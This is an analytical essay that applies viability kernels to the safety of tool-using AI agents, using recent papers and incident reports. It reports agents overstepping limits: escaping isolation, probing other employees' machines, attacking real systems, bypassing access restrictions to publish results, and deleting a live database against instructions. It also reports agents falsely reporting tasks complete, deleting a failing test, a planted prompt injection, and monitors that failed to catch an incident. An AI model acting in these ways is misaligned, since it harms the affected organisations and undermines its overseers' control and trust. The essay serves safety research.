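Karnik and Bansal's *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) defines the set of doomed hidden states, from which every available control leads to a harmful response within a time limit. This set is the complement of a finite-horizon kernel.

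*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) examines how likely a model is to produce harmful text if nobody intervenes. An exact answer would require checking every continuation, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens. The paper's method keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. Keeping three per step leaves 59,049 continuations, few enough to add up the probability of the harmful ones exactly. However, a total of zero doesn't rule out harm in the continuations it discarded.

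All three methods are about what a model writes. But when an agent writes a sentence, it can be harmless or disastrous depending on the agent's permissions. For example, "delete the folder" does nothing if the agent isn't allowed to delete it.

### A certificate for tool calls

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, leave the model's internals aside and analyse its tool calls. They reduce the whole transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write access and whether it has obtained confirmation. From logs, they estimate how each tool call changes these facts. A filter, which they call a shield, lists the permitted calls in each state. The worst probability of harm within k more steps is then

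V_k(s) = max over permitted calls a and plausible probabilities q of Σ q(s′) V_(k−1)(s′)

where V is 1 in harmful states. The safety value function assumes that the agent makes the best choices, but this formula assumes it makes the worst ones. The result therefore holds for any model behind the shield, and an operator can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

If the logs have too few examples of a call in some state, the method assumes the worst outcome from a list of everything the call could return. Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system, using logs of 4,000 episodes in which a well-behaved agent never took either of the two routes to harm. A method that relied on the estimated probabilities forbade nothing and certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent caused harm every time under it. Baheri and Wei's shield forbade 4.2% of the possible state-action pairs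 and prevented all harm.

They then tested seven controllers with and without the shield: a scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 models, each in two settings. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, between zero and 84.7% of episodes were unsafe, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes were unsafe. The largest model completed its task as often with the shield as without it, in 55.3% of episodes at one setting. A smaller model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because, after a blocked call, it obtained the confirmation it had skipped.

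This result is stronger evidence than the other designs provide, but it comes from a very small world with six tools and a ten-step limit. The proof also assumes that the agent can halt safely from every state that isn't already harmful, so every such state is in the viability kernel, as in Marín and Chaudhary's theorem. Baheri and Wei's result is still informative because they also bound the risk while the agent keeps working. The halting assumption would fail for an agent with orders it can't cancel, and the certificate would then no longer hold.

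### What the state of an agent has to contain

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (March 2026) separates an agent's context (the model's current input text) from its persistent memory, the state of systems outside the model and the history of its actions. *Planarian* (2026) further divides the state of those systems into local files and running processes, and the state of remote services. This distinction matters for recovery because an operator can restore local files from a backup, but doing so doesn't cancel an order placed with a supplier.

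A kernel depends on what the agent could do, not on what the model is inclined to do, so the state used to compute it need not include everything that affects the model's behavior. If a filter can override every action, the model's context matters only where it affects which actions are available. For example, an agent that has lost the number of a running job may be unable to cancel it. Predicting what the model will do without a filter requires a state that includes much more, such as the model's context, memory and version.

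| Part of the state | Example | Consequence of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Write access to a database | The calculation relies on actions that the agent can't take |
| Commitments | An unbilled order for 40 dollars | The agent appears to be within its budget |
| Past effects | A customer list already sent | A permanent breach appears repairable |
| Limits and their schedule | A storage quota that falls on Friday | The result is a frozen-time kernel |
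| Context | An instruction hidden in a web page | Nobody can predict the model's next proposal |
| Persistent memory | A wrong payment address saved last month | A later session repeats the error |

Some practical systems already record some of the information that a viability-kernel calculation could use as its state. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records each planned step's required permissions, its estimated cost and whether it is irreversible. Across a session, the monitor also tracks total cost, accumulated permissions and the people or systems exposed. NEXUS itself uses rules and a learned risk score rather than a kernel calculation.

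### Whether anyone can model the dynamics

A state is adequate if, given the next action, it yields the same probabilities for what follows as the complete history would. The complete history is always adequate, but it never repeats, so its probabilities can't be estimated from logs. A short list of facts does repeat, but it may group together situations with different futures. For example, a dashboard that shows only money spent has this problem.

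Baheri and Wei tested their logs for this problem by checking whether the previous state helped to predict the next one. With the full list of facts, none of the 15 state-action pairs they could test showed a dependence. When they removed the fact about confirmation, four of seven pairs did. They stress that such a test can expose an inadequate state but can't prove one adequate.

Small errors also add up over time. If the hidden history can shift the next-state probabilities by η (the sum of the absolute changes), the bound on harm over T steps rises by up to Tη/2. With ten steps and η = 0.08, the increase can reach 0.4, eight times the 5% risk budget in the file-system test. To keep the extra risk within 5% over those ten steps, η would have to be at most 0.01.

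Pandya and colleagues' method needs a simulator that reproduces the consequences of actions, and they say many kinds of agent still lack one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists further obstacles for any guardrail: judgements about whether a rule applies can be wrong, some effects are irreversible, actions can carry unlimited amounts of data, and hostile text can influence what the model proposes. An agent with fixed tools and clear accounting rules avoids some of these, but one that browses the web and writes to strangers faces them all, and a list of yes-or-no facts is unlikely to capture its dynamics.

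Where such a list does work, it also makes changing constraints easier to handle. Baheri and Wei's certificate holds only while the environment, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same. But if a new rule can be expressed with the existing facts and the tools behave as before, the logged probabilities remain valid. The operator can then mark the newly forbidden states as harmful and rerun the calculation, which took a few seconds per shield in their experiments. If someone may revoke a permission at any moment, the operator can include its loss among the possible outcomes of every call, so that the shield accounts for it in advance. Recalculating after the revocation would be too late if the agent had already taken a step that it needed the permission to reverse.

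## Observations of deployed AI agents

The proofs about moving constraints assume that the agent knows, or can at least bound, how a constraint will change. Published accounts of deployed agents describe some changes like that, but more often the constraint stayed the same and the agent stopped following it or was wrong about it from the start. We can distinguish these cases by using K̂ for the agent's estimate of the constraint set K.

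| Shift | What changes in the mathematics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten rules | The constraint set K(t) | An operator cuts a storage quota |
| Lapsed rules | The estimate K̂, while K stays the same | A summary of a long task leaves out the quota |
| Changed surroundings | The dynamics, and through them what K demands of the agent | The service that deletes old files stops running |
| Mistaken context | Nothing moves, but K̂ is wrong from the start | The agent takes a live database for a test copy |

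A new kernel is needed when the rules are rewritten or the agent's surroundings change. The old kernel is still correct if the rules have lapsed or the agent is mistaken about its context. In those cases, the operator has to repair the estimated kernel, K̂, or put a filter between the agent and its tools.

### Rewritten rules

The most visible rewrites are of the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. Anthropic made a similar change in January 2026. Its new constitution for the Claude models replaced a list of principles with explanations of the reasons behind them, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

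The theory fits these rewrites only partly. A new text takes effect on some date, as a new storage limit does, so K(t) jumps. But values such as honesty and care don't define a sharp boundary. Two competent readers may disagree about whether a state is in K, and the kernel isn't well defined until someone settles the question. Anthropic also uses its constitution in training, so a rewrite can change what later models tend to do as well as what they are allowed to do.

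Restrictions on tools are closer to the storage example. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past the controls meant to isolate them and entered another company's systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the company's response. Among other measures, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection.

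Such a rule reduces the agent's set of controls. The viability kernel can then only shrink or stay the same, because the agent has fewer ways to keep within the constraints, while the invariance kernel can only grow or stay the same, because the agent has fewer ways to break them. This is a good trade for an operator who doesn't trust the agent's choices, provided that the removed actions are really unavailable. On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in the network's configuration to put questions to an outside chatbot, which meant that its control set was larger than OpenAI had planned for.

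### Lapsed rules

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the lapsing of rules during a task "constraint drift". The constraint set stays the same, but the constraints have less influence on the agents' actions. They define a constraint as having force if it is available at the moment of action, tied to the authority under which the agent acts, checkable against the action's effects, and possible to reconstruct afterwards.

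The running example is a group of coding agents. After being summarized a few times, an instruction not to delete anything outside one folder may become an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. Permission to read may become permission to edit when one agent hands work to another. An access key may end up in an internal message, or a log may record a deletion without recording why it was allowed. An agent rewarded for passing tests may delete a failing test.

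Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks among cooperating agents. They compared a filter on the final answer with a check on every transfer of information.

| Protection | Leaks in the final answer | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory | Leaks anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
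| Check on every transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

A user who reads only the final answer would miss most of the leaks. It's less clear that the numbers show drift, because they compare channels rather than early and late stages of a task. A rule that never governed internal messages would produce the same table as one that gradually lost its force. The runs were recordings, so nobody knows whether live agents would have finished their work after the check removed information, or found another way to pass it on.

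Li and colleagues then searched for a policy that hides forbidden data without removing permitted information. The best one kept all the permitted information but still exposed forbidden data in 1.7% of the runs held back for testing. At that rate, the chance of no leak in 100 independent runs would be 0.983¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. A stricter policy leaked nothing but removed everything the final answers were allowed to contain.

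Their proposed remedy keeps the rules outside the model, in a signed record with a version number. A critical action goes ahead only if the agent cites the current version and the action passes every rule in it. This would stop an agent working from a stale summary and would also handle rewritten rules. But it checks each action against K and doesn't look ahead, so it would keep approving the actions of the agent that starts with 75 records until that agent was in breach.

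OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figure for how quickly the models forgot instructions.

*Agent Drift* (2026) gives rates of drift from 847 simulated workflows. Rath found that a stability score fell below the threshold for detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. The score fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first, and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. By 500 interactions, 53.2% of the simulated financial-analysis systems and 31.8% of the simulated enterprise-automation systems had drifted. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions and do not measure the behavior of working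 agents. Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless cite the median of 73 as observed data to support their claim that agents without adaptive oversight break a constraint within hundreds of operations.

### Changed surroundings

A rule can demand something new of an agent although nobody has edited it. Split the state into a part a that describes the agent and a part e that describes its surroundings. K is then a fixed set of pairs, and in surroundings e it allows the agent the states

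K_e = { a : (a, e) ∈ K }

Suppose the rule is to keep data only on current customers. When a customer leaves, *e* changes, *K_e* shrinks, and the agent has to delete a file it could keep the day before. An observer who records only *a* will think someone has rewritten the rules. Recording *e* as well lets an engineer treat the departure as an ordinary disturbance and compute a discriminating kernel.

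Clear cases of this are scarce, perhaps because incident reports concentrate on what the agent did. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) briefly mentions one, from a two-week study in which agents had their own email accounts, chat access, storage and command lines. The agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run until a software upgrade partway through fixed some of the faults. If an agent depends on a nightly clean-up to stay under its quota, a viability kernel that assumes the clean-up always runs includes states from which the agent can no longer stay under that quota.

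OpenAI describes another case from its tests of new safeguards on the long-running model. The model found that a resource it had been using was gone and began searching other machines without a good reason, including some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI rated this as low severity. The rules hadn't changed, but the permitted route to the goal may have disappeared, and the model looked for other routes.

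### Mistaken context

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. Attacks that would have been acceptable in a simulation were therefore serious breaches.

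Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already disclosed three of the incidents, which Anthropic then considered closer to operational failures. The models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. In this report's terms, that would mean K̂ was wrong and the models acted reasonably on it. The September assessment withdraws much of that explanation. It finds that the models' reasoning was biased, in that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

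Anthropic's experiments come close to testing where the fault lay. If only K̂ is wrong, correcting it should correct the behaviour. The researchers restarted the models from points within the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. For Claude Mythos 5, clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Its failure can't have been just a mistaken estimate, and recalculating the kernel would not have helped, because the model kept choosing harmful actions when harmless ones were available.

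An agent's mistake about its context can also spread to its monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened reliably caught such behaviour.

An agent can also be wrong about whose instructions count. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that complied with people who weren't their owners and disclosed sensitive information, which according to Marín and Chaudhary included 124 email records. OpenAI's long-running model was told to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark it was working on asked for a public submission. The model got around restrictions on outside access and submitted publicly. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method,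 and a series of later record entries cite it. Closing the submission meant that none was open, as the rules required, but it could not make the results private again.

Shapira and colleagues also found agents that reported a task as complete when the state of the system did not match the report. Such a report can prevent recovery, because an agent that has recorded a secret as deleted has no reason to try again. One agent had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its whole email client to protect a secret, much as the computing agent locked its own account. It did not properly check that the secret was gone.

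### Incidents without a denominator

A single successful attempt in *Agents of Chaos* shows that a weakness exists, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, and Shapira and colleagues chose eleven cases to describe. They also report attempts that didn't succeed, such as a request for help with forged email, which the agent refused.

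Anthropic, unusually, has published how many transcripts it searched. Its widest scan covered about 481 million and found only the same four incidents. But most of those transcripts came from training and testing rather than customer use, and many probably gave the models no chance to reach a real system. A failure that is very rare across all runs can still be the usual outcome in a critical situation. When Anthropic rebuilt the critical situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

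The same company made the models, ran the search and wrote the account. It deserves credit for revising its July explanation, but the revision also shows how wrong a first account can be. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. Cases in which operators rewrite the rules are probably under-reported for a different reason. If an operator cuts a quota and this leaves the agent slightly over it for an afternoon, the incident is too minor for anyone to write a paper about.

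### A deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) relies largely on posts by the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live data and its backups, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

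*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, so the deletion was partly a failure to follow a rule. When Crane questioned the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If so, the agent also misjudged the dynamics. That explanation deserves some caution, because Anthropic concluded from its own incidents that it had relied too heavily on what its models said they believed.

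Before the deletion, the agent was well inside the viability kernel because it could have stopped and asked. Afterwards, only some of what was lost could be restored.

| Restored | Not restored |
|---|---|
| The database, apparently in full | About 30 hours of disrupted service |
| Three months of reservations | Pick-ups at which staff couldn't find the customer's booking |
| Access to the backups | Sign-ups that failed during the outage |

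Railway recovered the data from disaster backups that it also keeps at another site. Its chief executive said that his team restored everything within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane. The minimal time of crisis was therefore probably about half an hour, if the right person at Railway had known at once. The actual time was about sixty times longer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway's first replies had suggested the data was beyond recovery, and that its interface made the backups look unavailable. The state was always recoverable in the sense that a return was possible, but neither the agent nor Crane could observe this, and only Railway's staff had the controls to carry it out.

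None of the accounts of deployed agents discussed here includes the measured state that a kernel calculation needs, with permissions, commitments and backups listed before the failure. For PocketOS, people reconstructed part of that state afterwards. During those 30 hours, a calculation based on what Crane could see would have classified the data as lost.

### Seventy actions after the order to stop

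OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts the output of models in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At an assumed rate of two actions per second, an agent could take up to 35 × 2 = 70 actions after that decision. To guarantee that the halt comes in time, the agent must therefore always be more than 70 actions away from anything irreversible.

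This is a stricter condition than viability, because an operator who orders a stop has usually lost confidence in the agent's choices. Let S₀ be the set of states in which stopping is safe, and define

Sₙ₊₁ = { s ∈ Sₙ : f(s, u) ∈ Sₙ for every u }

This is the removal procedure for the kernel with "some u" replaced by "every u". The agent must be in S₇₀ whenever the order might come. The PocketOS agent was one command away from deleting the database, and the deletion took nine seconds. If someone had ordered a 35-second stop at the moment the command went out, the stop could have come 26 seconds too late.

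The 35 seconds also start only after somebody decides to act. In the September case, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring took up to 15 minutes to detect the contact with the outside chatbot. A person began investigating three minutes after that, and the job stopped about two and a half hours later. At two actions per second, an agent would take 1,800 actions in 15 minutes and 18,000 in two and a half hours. OpenAI is trying to shorten the 35 seconds further, but that would remove only a small part of such a delay.

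The number of agents also matters. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. At the same rate, that many agents could take 700,000 actions in 35 seconds, and if they share a budget, the safety margin has to cover what all of them might spend. Control Room also stops model output if the system itself fails, so an agent can be halted without an order. A technical fault could stop it at any moment, including halfway through replacing an access key.

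After the incident, Railway made deletions through its programming interface recoverable for 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already were. Previously, deletions through the interface took effect at once. Even with delays as long as those in OpenAI's September case, an operator would have about 45 hours left to undo a deletion. Holding outgoing messages would give the same protection against leaks, but would delay the messages.
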